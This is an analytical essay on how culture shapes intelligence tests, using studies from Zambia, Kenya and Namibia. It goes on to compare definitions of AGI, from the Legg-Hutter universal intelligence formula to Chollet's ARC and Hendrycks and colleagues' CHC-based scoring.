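Several of the clearest experiments on this question took place in Zambia. One team gave more than 2,700 six-year-olds a reasoning test widely used in the West. Each child saw a row of coloured circles, squares or triangles on paper and pointed to the option that continued the pattern. Two years later, the researchers tested a comparable sample with the same patterns built from familiar three-dimensional objects. Zuilkowski and colleagues reported that the average score rose from 2.7 out of 10 on paper to 4.5 with objects, and the most common score rose from 1 to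 5.

Items 2 to 7 all used simple alternating patterns. From the first of these items to the last, the share of children answering correctly fell from 49 to 13 per cent on paper, but only from 59 to 43 per cent with objects. Since the logic was the same in both versions, something about the printed shapes must have added difficulty, unless the two groups of children differed. They might have, because different children took each version, and in the two years between the two tests preschools could have opened or testers improved.

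Serpell's earlier experiment avoids this weakness. Zambian and English schoolchildren copied shapes in three materials. The Zambian children did worse with pencil and paper, better when bending strips of wire, and equally well in clay. If they had been generally worse at perceiving or reproducing shapes, they should have done worse in all three. A general lack of effort or unease with strangers would not explain why they did better with wire either. Serpell attributes the results to the children having had more practice with some materials than with others.

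The format of a problem also affects performance within rich countries. *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* (Sternberg, 2002) describes Jean Lave's study of shoppers in Berkeley, California, who could work out the better buy in a supermarket but failed at the same arithmetic when given it as abstract problems in a classroom. Brazilian street children who did the sums for their own small businesses had similar trouble with school mathematics.

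### Timed tests

The time limit is another part of the format, and in Zambia it may have made children who could read a little seem unable to read at all. The Early Grade Reading Assessment, an American test that Zambian researchers adapted to seven local languages, has a timed section in which children read invented words aloud. Of more than 4,000 rural pupils in the 2012 survey, 90 per cent failed this section completely.

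Researchers also gave the timed test to 172 second-grade children in the capital, Lusaka, who had taken an untimed decoding test a year earlier. On the timed test, 81 per cent scored zero, but only 27 per cent had scored below 6 out of 20 on the untimed one. So at least 54 per cent of the children (81 minus 27) scored 6 or more on the untimed test in first grade and zero on the timed test a year later.

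Half the children probably hadn't forgotten how to read. But the time limit may not explain the whole difference in results, because the two tests differed in other ways too, and a score of 6 out of 20 is not fluent reading. Some theorists also hold that children must read quickly to understand long passages, in which case a timed test measures a useful skill. Studies in rich countries have often found that faster readers understand more. In Kenya, the strength of that link varied with whether the text was in the child's first, second or third language.

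Children may also choose to work slowly. *A psychometric evaluation of the NIH Toolbox fluid cognition tests* reports that a card-sorting task from an American set of tests, adapted for Kenyan children, was of limited use because of a preference for accuracy over speed and because about a quarter of the children could not match cards by shape. A low score on this task alone cannot show whether a child thinks slowly, works carefully or is unfamiliar with the shapes.

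### What schooling adds

Card sorting is a standard test of executive function, which is people's control over their own attention and actions. A child might sort cards by colour, then have to sort the same cards by shape. Psychologists have treated success at about age five as a normal milestone. In *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave this and other standard tests to 283 children and teenagers. Some lived in the United Kingdom, and some were Tsimane children in Bolivia with limited schooling. The rest came from closely related peoples in the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola. Some of this last group attended good schools, and others had never been to school.

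When a tester asked children over ten to switch to a new sorting rule, none of the British children and one of 41 schooled Kunene children kept using the old one, compared with six of 31 Tsimane children and seven of 20 unschooled Kunene children. At least 90 per cent of each group had sorted correctly by the first rule, so most had understood how to sort. The groups differed even more when asked to repeat a list of words backwards. Nearly all the British and schooled Kunene children could reverse at least two words, but most of the children without good schooling could not, even after hearing the instructions up to four times.

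The Kunene children were not randomly assigned to school, and families who send their children may differ from those who don't. Kroupin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed schooling as a cause and that poor nutrition, stress or genes could contribute, but they doubt these explain the whole gap. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which would be hard to do with less self-control than a British five-year-old. The tests more likely measure both a general human capacity and a habit of following arbitrary rules, which children learn at school.

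Even brief teaching can change children's scores on ability tests. In Tanzania, Sternberg's team tested 358 schoolchildren on sorting, logic and a game of twenty questions, taught them for five to ten minutes per test, and tested them again. Their scores rose more than those of a control group of 100 untaught children. The first and second scores correlated at about 0.8 in the control group but only about 0.3 in the taught group, because the short lessons had changed which children scored highest. The second scores also predicted performance on other cognitive measures better than the first did. Much of the variation in the first scores probably reflected how familiar each child was with tests.

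### When the test comes from the village

Mallory Wober, who studied *obugezi* in Uganda, urged psychologists to ask how well other peoples do their own tricks, rather than "how well can they do our tricks?" Serpell and colleagues developed the *Panga Munthu* ("make a person") test in Zambia as an attempt to do this. The child models a person in clay, a common form of play in Africa, and a scorer awards up to 25 points for detail. In a national sample of over 3,000 schoolchildren, scores did not differ consistently between town and country children.

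The researcher Ngenda gave the test to children aged four to six on the Copperbelt, a mining province. At a preschool in town, the scores of 60 children correlated at 0.75 with a teacher's ratings of their intelligence. In a rural community without preschools, children's scores correlated at only 0.21 with parents' ratings, which was not statistically significant. Squared, these correlations mean that the scores shared 56 per cent of their variation with the teacher's ratings and about 4 per cent with the parents'.

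The parents may have been rating responsibility while the teacher rated something closer to what the test measures, which would fit what Zambian parents say about intelligence. But the difference could also come from how the ratings were made. The teacher could compare dozens of children with one another, while each parent rated his or her own child, and parents differ in how generous they are. Even if every parent had shared the teacher's concept exactly, their ratings would have been noisier and the correlation lower. Separating the two explanations would require several villagers to rate the same group of children.

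In *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (2001), Sternberg and colleagues went further by testing knowledge that the test-makers themselves lacked. They asked 85 children aged 12 to 15 in western Kenya how to identify herbal medicines, where they come from, what they treat and how much to take. Most of the children had parasitic infections, and children in the village used such knowledge about once a week on themselves or others. The children also took a standard test of abstract reasoning and vocabulary tests in English and Dholuo.

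Children who knew more about herbal medicines tended to know fewer words, but their knowledge of herbs had no correlation with abstract reasoning. The negative link with school-type measures remained after the researchers controlled for family wealth and status. They suggest that children have limited time to learn both. Most children in the village leave school before finishing and will live by farming, so some families put their effort into local knowledge and others into schoolwork.

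If that is right, the result is weaker evidence against *g* than it first appears. Suppose two equally able girls spend their afternoons differently, one with a healer and the other with a textbook. Their scores would produce a negative correlation between knowledge of herbs and vocabulary, without the girls having different kinds of mind. Sternberg's own theory allows for this. *Academic and practical intelligence* says that the same basic mental processes underlie both kinds of intelligence, and that correlations between tests of the two can be positive, trivial or negative depending on the setting.

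Critics also object that the sample was small and came from one village. Warne points out in the notes that two papers appear to use the same children, though they report sample sizes of 85 and 86, and that the correlation matrix in one of them was not "positive definite", a mathematical fault that can come from missing data, redundant scores or an error. Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, accuses the wider research programme of ignoring contrary evidence and reporting results selectively.

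One could also object that a quiz about herbs tests achievement rather than intelligence. Sternberg replies that every intelligence test measures a form of developing expertise, which is clearly true of vocabulary tests. He argues that it is also true of abstract reasoning tests, because scores on them have risen over the generations even faster than scores on knowledge tests, and too quickly for genes to be the cause. His reply doesn't prove that knowing herbs is intelligence, but it does show that anyone who excludes the herb quiz because it tests learned knowledge will have trouble justifying vocabulary tests.

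Sternberg also suspected that *g* is partly a product of Western schooling, which trains many skills at once, and that it would be weaker among children who learn a single craft as apprentices. Warne and Burningham's 94 samples are evidence against a strong version of this idea, but they don't refute it, because a non-industrialised country can still have many schools.

### Criticisms of CHC theory

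The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which puts *g* above a layer of broad abilities, has some international support. *Cross-National Generalizability of WISC-V and CHC Broad Ability Constructs* cites a systematic review which found that the theory's structure generalises across cultures. Scores on a leading children's intelligence test also met strict criteria for invariance across the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, but these are all rich, mainly English-speaking countries. Fewer studies have used nationally representative samples elsewhere. A comparison of French and French-speaking Swiss children on an earlier version of the test supported only the weaker kind of equivalence, in which the factors have the same meaning but the scores may not be comparable.

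The theory also has an internal puzzle, described in *More than “just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026). Vocabulary and other tests of cultural knowledge are usually the best single measures of *g*. Tests of fluid reasoning would be expected to be better, because fluid intelligence is the broad ability so close to *g* that the two are statistically indistinguishable in some large studies.

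A vocabulary test can load more highly on *g* than a pattern test does, even if fluid intelligence loads more highly on *g* than crystallized intelligence does. A test's loading on *g* is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on *g*. In an invented example, fluid intelligence loads on *g* at 1.0 and the pattern test loads on fluid intelligence at 0.65, so the pattern test loads on *g* at 0.65. Crystallized intelligence loads on *g* at only 0.85, but the vocabulary test loads on crystallized intelligence at 0.85, so the vocabulary test loads on *g* at 0.72.

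The arithmetic does not explain why the loadings follow this pattern. Cattell proposed that people use their fluid intelligence to acquire knowledge, so a large vocabulary reflects past reasoning. Sarraf and colleagues note that direct evidence for this is weak, and propose two distinct general factors, one behind reasoning and one built up from knowledge. Another theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops, which would make *g* a useful index of the result but not a cause of anything. These disputes matter for testing across cultures because a psychologist who drops culturally loaded items to be fair may lose some of the best measures of *g*, but keeping them means partly measuring familiarity with a culture.

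### Which abilities the factor summarises

If a large group of people takes two different and varied sets of cognitive tests, the two general factors (*g*) correlate highly and rank people in much the same order, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. Swapping one reasoning test for another, or number series for analogies, therefore makes little difference, which is a good reason to doubt that *g* is whatever the tester wants it to be.

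*Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* states that this holds only if the tests measure intelligence broadly enough. To apply that condition, someone has to decide what a broad sample of intelligence includes. Kenyan villagers might consider a set of tests narrow if it included nothing about herbs, errands or dealings with neighbours, however many kinds of puzzle it contained.

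Suppose the villagers built their own test battery, with ten tests of farming, healing and settling quarrels and one of English vocabulary. If the ten correlated positively with one another, as tests of skill usually do, factor analysis would produce a general factor from them. Vocabulary might have a low or even negative loading on that factor, and so look like a specialised skill for people who plan to leave the village. The villagers' factor and Warne and Burningham's could both be real patterns in the same children's scores, and a child could rank high on one and low on the other.

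## What counts as intelligence when AGI is defined by goals, paid work or learning?

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing between the villagers' tests and the psychologists' by counting every task that a computer could set. Others chose what to count and defended their choice, for example only valuable work or only efficient learning. Unlike Burnell and colleagues' framework, none of these definitions starts from a list of human mental faculties.

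### What seventy definitions have in common

Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias, psychologists and AI researchers, and found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with an environment, it concerns success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features in their own definition, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments.

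This summary omits some of what they collected. The psychologist Stoddard wanted intelligent activities to have social value, and Howard Gardner wanted them to produce something that a culture values. Cyril Burt took the opposite view and called intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral". A summary of common features has to drop rare ones, but which features are rare depends on the sources. Every dictionary and encyclopedia in the collection is in English. A similar collection of what people say about *nzelu*, *ngana* and *ngom* might well have had responsibility among the common features.

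Legg and Hutter's definition partly allows for cultural differences in what counts as intelligence. Anne Anastasi defines intelligence as the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture, and Legg and Hutter reply that culture is part of the agent's environment. An agent living among the Chewa would therefore need whatever the Chewa reward, including reliability. But on this account, reliability counts only as a means to something else.

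### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition into an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, which can be anything that chooses actions in the light of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a job, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
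- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.

Legg and Hutter took the idea of reward from animal experiments. An experimenter can't explain a goal to a rat, so they reward it with food when it does the right thing. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

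Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

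Suppose there are only two environments, a number game with a complexity of 2 and a market with a complexity of 5, where traders lose customers if they cheat. The weights are 2^(−2), or 0.25, for the game and 2^(−5), or about 0.031, for the market. Agent X is good at the game and bad in the market, while agent Y is mediocre at the game and perfect in the market.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
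| Reward in the number game | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reward in the market | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Score if the game has complexity 2 and the market 5 | 0.228 | 0.156 |
| Score if the game has complexity 5 and the market 2 | 0.053 | 0.266 |

X's first score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.1, or about 0.228, which is higher than Y's 0.156. A different reference machine might have built-in instructions for buying and selling, so that the market takes two bits to describe and the number game takes five. With that machine, the same agents would score 0.053 (X) and 0.266 (Y), so Y would win.

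### Why the reference machine matters

The choice of machine can change the weights greatly. Mathematicians often treat it as harmless because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. A few extra bits hardly matter to a description a million bits long, but three bits change a weight by a factor of eight, and a hundred bits change it by a factor of more than 10^30.

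Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if everyone used a simple machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect could be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that is designed to get the highest possible score for a given reference machine. One possible environment gives zero reward for ever if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward for ever if it starts with any other action. A computer could simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum. If a different reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and spreads the other 0.1 per cent over all the others, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with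 a different action scores at least 0.999.

The same method can give a useless agent a high intelligence score. Suppose an environment behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If this environment has enough weight, an agent that follows the policy scores almost as high as any agent can, even if the policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

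These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that could be used to exclude them. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable ranking this required does not exist. Allowing only machines that are easy to translate into some standard machine leaves the problem of choosing the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial answer, a condition that any class of suitable machines would have to meet.

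The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that two sensible choices of machine would give very different results for real AI systems. When Legg and Hutter compared a few simple learning programs, the order was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. But the proof does show that, although the formula includes every task, mathematics alone cannot settle how much each one counts, so somebody has to decide. Legg and Hutter had raised the same question about human tests, writing that cultures emphasise different abilities and that truly objective comparisons may be impossible.

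Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, sought a workable substitute and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. The formula remains influential as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to describe a continuum from AGI to superintelligence, partly because a continuum reduces the need for an exact AGI threshold.

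### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A definition like this appeals because people urgently want to know when machines could replace them. It also suggests ways of measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe Nils Nilsson's 2005 "employment test", which measures the fraction of human jobs that AI can do acceptably, and a test from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

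A definition of AGI can also use profit instead of ability. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025), OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate more than $100 billion in profit. This definition could include a mediocre system that has no competitors and exclude a brilliant one that its makers give away.

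The charter does not say whether bringing up a child is economically valuable. An economist could price unpaid care at what a nanny would charge, but if only paid work counts, feeding a toddler is valuable in a nursery and not at home. Suppose a town does 100 hours of useful work, of which 60 are paid and 40 are unpaid care, and an AI outperforms people in 35 of the paid hours and none of the unpaid ones. It outperforms them at 58 per cent of the paid work, which qualifies it as AGI if only paid work counts, but at only 35 per cent of all the work. Chewa and Dagomba parents judge a child by errands such as fetching water, which would mostly be among the unpaid hours.

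Even if the definition included unpaid care, a system could meet it while failing at all forms of care, because it needs to be better than humans at only "most" valuable work. It is also unclear what outperforming a grandmother would mean, since a child values her company partly because she is the child's grandmother.

The charter may, however, be closer to *nzelu* than it looks in one respect. Employers want bookkeepers who don't steal and nurses who turn up, so a system that did most jobs well would need some of the reliability that Chewa parents look for. An ability test that a system takes once, under supervision, might not measure this. But employers value honesty only where it benefits them, and a salesman who misleads customers may outperform an honest one.

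Economic definitions have also become narrower. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, many in the field limited it to tasks done at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. The narrowing seems to reflect what engineers could build more than any new idea about intelligence.

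### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. He argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. If one system masters a new game in 20 rounds and another needs 20 million, they may end up playing equally well, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

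Subasioglu and Subasioglu similarly argue that an AI's score on any test of what it can do now mixes its capacity with its exposure to the material. Nobody considers an adult unintelligent for failing to answer questions about a subject she has never encountered. Sternberg's short lessons in Tanzania revealed the same problem in children's scores.

Legg and Hutter agree that learning quickly from experience matters, and their formula captures it. They would not count other kinds of efficiency, such as using less computing power, toward intelligence. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

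Comparing how efficiently two learners acquire a skill is fair only if they start with the same knowledge. Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, therefore relies on "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists believe all humans have from infancy or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as small numbers and simple geometry. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games whose rules and aim players have to discover for themselves.

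Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Chollet assumes a single range of tasks fits human experience. The finding that Zambian six-year-olds continued patterns better with familiar objects than on paper suggests one way this assumption could fail. Children everywhere may share core knowledge but differ in how easily they use it on a grid of coloured squares. Core knowledge also includes recognising that others have goals, but not any inclination to help with them.

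Other critics doubt that the grid puzzles test general ability. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that there was nothing general about ARC, calling it "so specific and weird". José Hernández-Orallo suggested that ARC might only measure how well a model recognises images, since earlier language models could solve similar problems when someone described the grids in words. Serpell had found a similar problem with pencil-and-paper tests, where results depended partly on familiarity with the medium.

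### Levels of AGI and a country of geniuses

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale of performance. At the lowest level of AI, "Emerging", a system matches an unskilled human. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper also separates narrow systems from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

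The framework ranks systems by what they can do, not how they do it, because researchers can measure performance but still understand little about the inner workings of many systems. It compares systems with skilled adults, who are easy to identify for translation or chess but harder to identify for comforting a frightened child or settling a quarrel between neighbours. The framework still allows tasks that are hard to quantify.

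They also hope that one scale will help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the same scale is best for all three. Suppose a model rises from the 50th to the 99th percentile in persuading people. On a scale of progress this is a clear improvement, but someone assessing risk would first want to know what the model persuades people to do.

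Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. This AI could work on its own for days or weeks and run as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Scientific ability is reasonable to emphasise, since the essay is mainly about how AI could speed up medicine and science. But the description would be a poor guide to who is intelligent in everyday life, because science prizes aren't awarded for qualities such as being reliable to one's neighbours.

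The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, takes almost the opposite view of general intelligence. His examples are haggling at a local market, managing the household's money and "deftly parenting", which he contrasts with the abilities of chess grandmasters and Nobel laureates. A system could meet Amodei's description long before it could do all of these things, or the other way round.

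### Individuals and groups

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues classify definitions of AGI by the choices their creators make, such as whether to require physical tasks and whether to require human-like mental processes or consider only results. The table compares the five definitions by what they require, the human baseline they use and whether they assess individuals.

| Definition | What the system has to do | Human baseline | What gets the score |
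|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Collect reward across all computable environments | None | Any agent |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | An autonomous system |
| Chollet's | Learn new skills efficiently | People with the same core knowledge | A single system |
| *Levels of AGI* | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Skilled adults | A single system |
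| Amodei's | Excel in most relevant fields | Nobel Prize winners | One model, which then runs as many copies |

An approach to intelligence can be individualistic in two senses. It may attribute intelligence only to individuals, or it may have testers examine each individual alone, even if the ability in question is social. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is not individualistic in the first sense, since he also compares machines with the combined intellectual ability of firms, academic communities and humanity as a whole. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues classify both Chollet and *Levels of AGI* as individualistic in the second sense, and contrast them with Blair Attard-Frost, who wants to study intelligence where people and machines work together.

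The Legg-Hutter formula is less individualistic than it looks, because it does not matter what is inside the agent. The agent π could be a village council, and its environment could be full of other agents. But the council would get one score for its total reward, and that score would be the same whether its members shared the reward fairly or one of them took everything. Amodei's country of geniuses is also a group, though its members start out as copies of one another, and the description covers what they could achieve, not how they would treat anyone.

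Testing systems alone has practical advantages. If an AI works with a team of nurses and the patients do well, the credit may belong to the nurses, and another AI tested with a worse team would look less intelligent than it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether testing in social settings would catch harms that now surprise developers after release, but they give no experiment to settle the question. It is plausible that such testing would help, since many of these harms depend on how users behave.

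### Intelligence as a means to any end

A system can also satisfy any of these definitions without being able to tell whether its goals are worth pursuing, although employers may require some honesty. When this view is stated explicitly, as the claim that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it the "instrumentality thesis". Bostrom's well-known example is a machine that is very good at turning the world into paperclips. It could be extremely intelligent by the Legg-Hutter formula, but it would not be wise by Gyekye's account of Akan thought, and Chewa parents would presumably deny that it had *nzelu*.

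Legg and Hutter had a technical reason for taking goals as given. If an agent could decide what counted as a reward, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward and do nothing else, which would make the measure meaningless. They compare this to a person taking drugs. Neutrality about goals also lets people with different values use the same measure. If the definition required good goals, a machine that planned a bank robbery perfectly would not count as intelligent, even though its skill at planning would make it a threat to the bank.

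The reply is that judging goals well is itself an ability, one that people improve with experience and often admire in others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues imagine machines that could question the goals people set them and refuse bad ones. They present the choice between these and obedient machines as a question of values that no experiment could settle.

People who reject the instrumentality thesis might still disagree about what to add to a definition of AGI. A Chewa parent who praises a child for listening and carrying out an errand wants something quite different from a machine that argues about the errand. *Nzelu* covers both obedience and good judgement, so we can't tell from the word which should prevail when they conflict. Adding "responsibility" to the definition would leave this unresolved, and a developer could meet the new requirement with a machine that did whatever its owner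 said.

### Should researchers stop aiming for AGI?

Some researchers think the search for a better definition is a mistake. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term creates an illusion of agreement, because people who want different things believe they share a goal. For example, they say that universal intelligence presents a choice about values as purely technical, and that commercial incentives shaped the research goal in the charter. They recommend pursuing many specific goals and involving a wider range of people in choosing them. If the field needs a single aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

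Specific goals have a clear advantage because people can check whether an AI has met them. For example, a trial can test whether an AI detects a certain cancer earlier than radiologists do. But "benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as "AGI", and people disagree about it for many of the same reasons. Choosing a specific goal also requires a judgement about what matters, as choosing the weights in the formula does, but that judgement is easier to see when someone has to name the goal than when it is implicit in the word "general".

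Subasioglu and Subasioglu would keep the goal but change its content. They propose "True Intelligence", which depends on how a system works inside, including how it combines its senses and organises its knowledge. They mainly object that performance definitions give engineers no guidance on what to build. That is true, but a definition doesn't have to give such guidance, just as a town can specify how much weight a bridge must bear without specifying its design.

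*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* questions whether general intelligence is worth having. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens its own survival. This comparison is a useful check on the assumption that more intelligence is always better, but it makes survival the measure of success, which is also a value judgment. Legg and Hutter had already written that if survival or number of offspring were the test of intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

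## What counts as intelligence when AGI is defined by human ability tests?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tests that psychologists give to people, whereas Legg and Hutter built their definition around tasks and OpenAI built its around jobs. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten domains worth ten percentage points each, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

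| Domain | What earns points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Decoding words, comprehension, writing, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adapting to new rules | 0 | 7 |
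| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks fast | 3 | 3 |
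| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, and Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who merged Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's, contributed to the paper. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in McGrew's version. They include smell, touch and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. None of the 16 concerns dealing with other people, so the lack of a social domain comes from CHC theory.

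*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* separates the origin of CHC theory, which predates the dispute about AGI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. The early origin is an advantage, since a company cannot quietly drop a domain in which its product does badly. But the equal weights, a tenth of the total for each domain, do not come from the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. Tests of fluid reasoning predict people's performance on other mental tasks well, but this may not hold for AI.

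"Well-educated" also sets a higher standard than the phrase suggests. A system can earn its points for science, social science and history with top marks in Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. A top mark often puts a student in about the top fifth of those who sit the exam. To get full marks on one kind of reasoning puzzle, a system has to reach the 90th percentile of a human population. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list. That is a much higher standard than having a degree, and many professors would not meet it.

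### Where the social abilities are

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, is the only social ability with its own score, and is worth two points. In a sample question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether Mary is likely to know. To earn both points, it must match human accuracy on two published sets of such questions (87.5 and 85.4 per cent). GPT-5 earned both.

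English usage (grammar, spelling and punctuation) is worth three points, and speed is worth ten. One of the speed points is for drawing circles on a screen quickly and accurately with a mouse, while understanding what other people think is worth two points. Baganda villagers placed their word for intelligence nearer to "slow" than to "fast", so they would probably find these weights strange.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that interpersonal skills are spread across the domains. Common sense includes knowing how people feel, and a system cannot caption photographs well unless it recognises emotions in faces. Their detailed test descriptions support this reply and go further than the examples they give:

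- To earn the two points for common sense, a system must exceed 80 per cent on a test of everyday moral judgement. One sample question is whether people would typically get angry on learning that someone had burned children for fun.
- One speed task is to pick out the angriest of several voices.
- Part of the score for voice depends on holding a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions.
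- Long-term memory storage includes remembering a user's preferences and applying them later without a reminder, which resembles the attentiveness that Chewa speakers call *-mvela*.
- Four points are for recalling facts without making any up. This is the nearest thing on the list to trustworthiness, and GPT-5 earned none of the four.

So the scheme covers a fair amount of social ability, but nearly all of it is knowledge. A cruel person can also predict that cruelty makes people angry. Even the four points for accuracy are earned by getting facts right, which a dishonest system could do and an honest one could fail to do. The reply is a good answer to the complaint that the definition ignores social understanding, but it does not address social responsibility, the disposition to be helpful, trustworthy and cooperative.

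Spreading social skills over several domains also makes social weaknesses hard to see. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile because a total can hide a serious weakness. But a system that misread every facial expression would lose points under visual processing, as would one that couldn't recognise a bicycle, so the two failures could look the same in the profile.

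### Whose general knowledge?

The sample questions on general knowledge mostly cover what an American education would teach, such as who the president of the United States is, what the Congress of Vienna was trying to achieve in 1815, and what "Manifest Destiny" meant for westward expansion. Others are about the Ottoman Empire, Iran's Guardian Council and the Benin Bronzes. For full marks in history, a system needs to be proficient in two of four subjects: European, American, world and art history. It could therefore get full marks with only European and American history, or with only world and art history.

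The popular culture questions are narrower. In one task, the tester plays the opening of "White Christmas", stops before the end of the line and asks for the next word. In another, the system has to say whether most people "in the country" have heard a piece of music, but the question does not name the country. Hendrycks and colleagues label their culture examples as centred on the United States. They also concede that their examples in general are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and suggest that others adapt them. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Science News that tests for AGI are flawed, just as IQ tests are imperfect and are constantly criticised for bias.

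A system that lost every point for history, culture and English usage would drop by seven points, two each for history and culture and three for English usage. Language and culture could affect somewhat more of the score than that, because the essay questions are in English and one memory test uses Hollywood films such as *Star Wars*. But most of the points are for things like arithmetic, memory and recognising objects, which a tester could measure using different content. However, the Zambian experiments with paper and wire showed that even a change of material can alter people's results.

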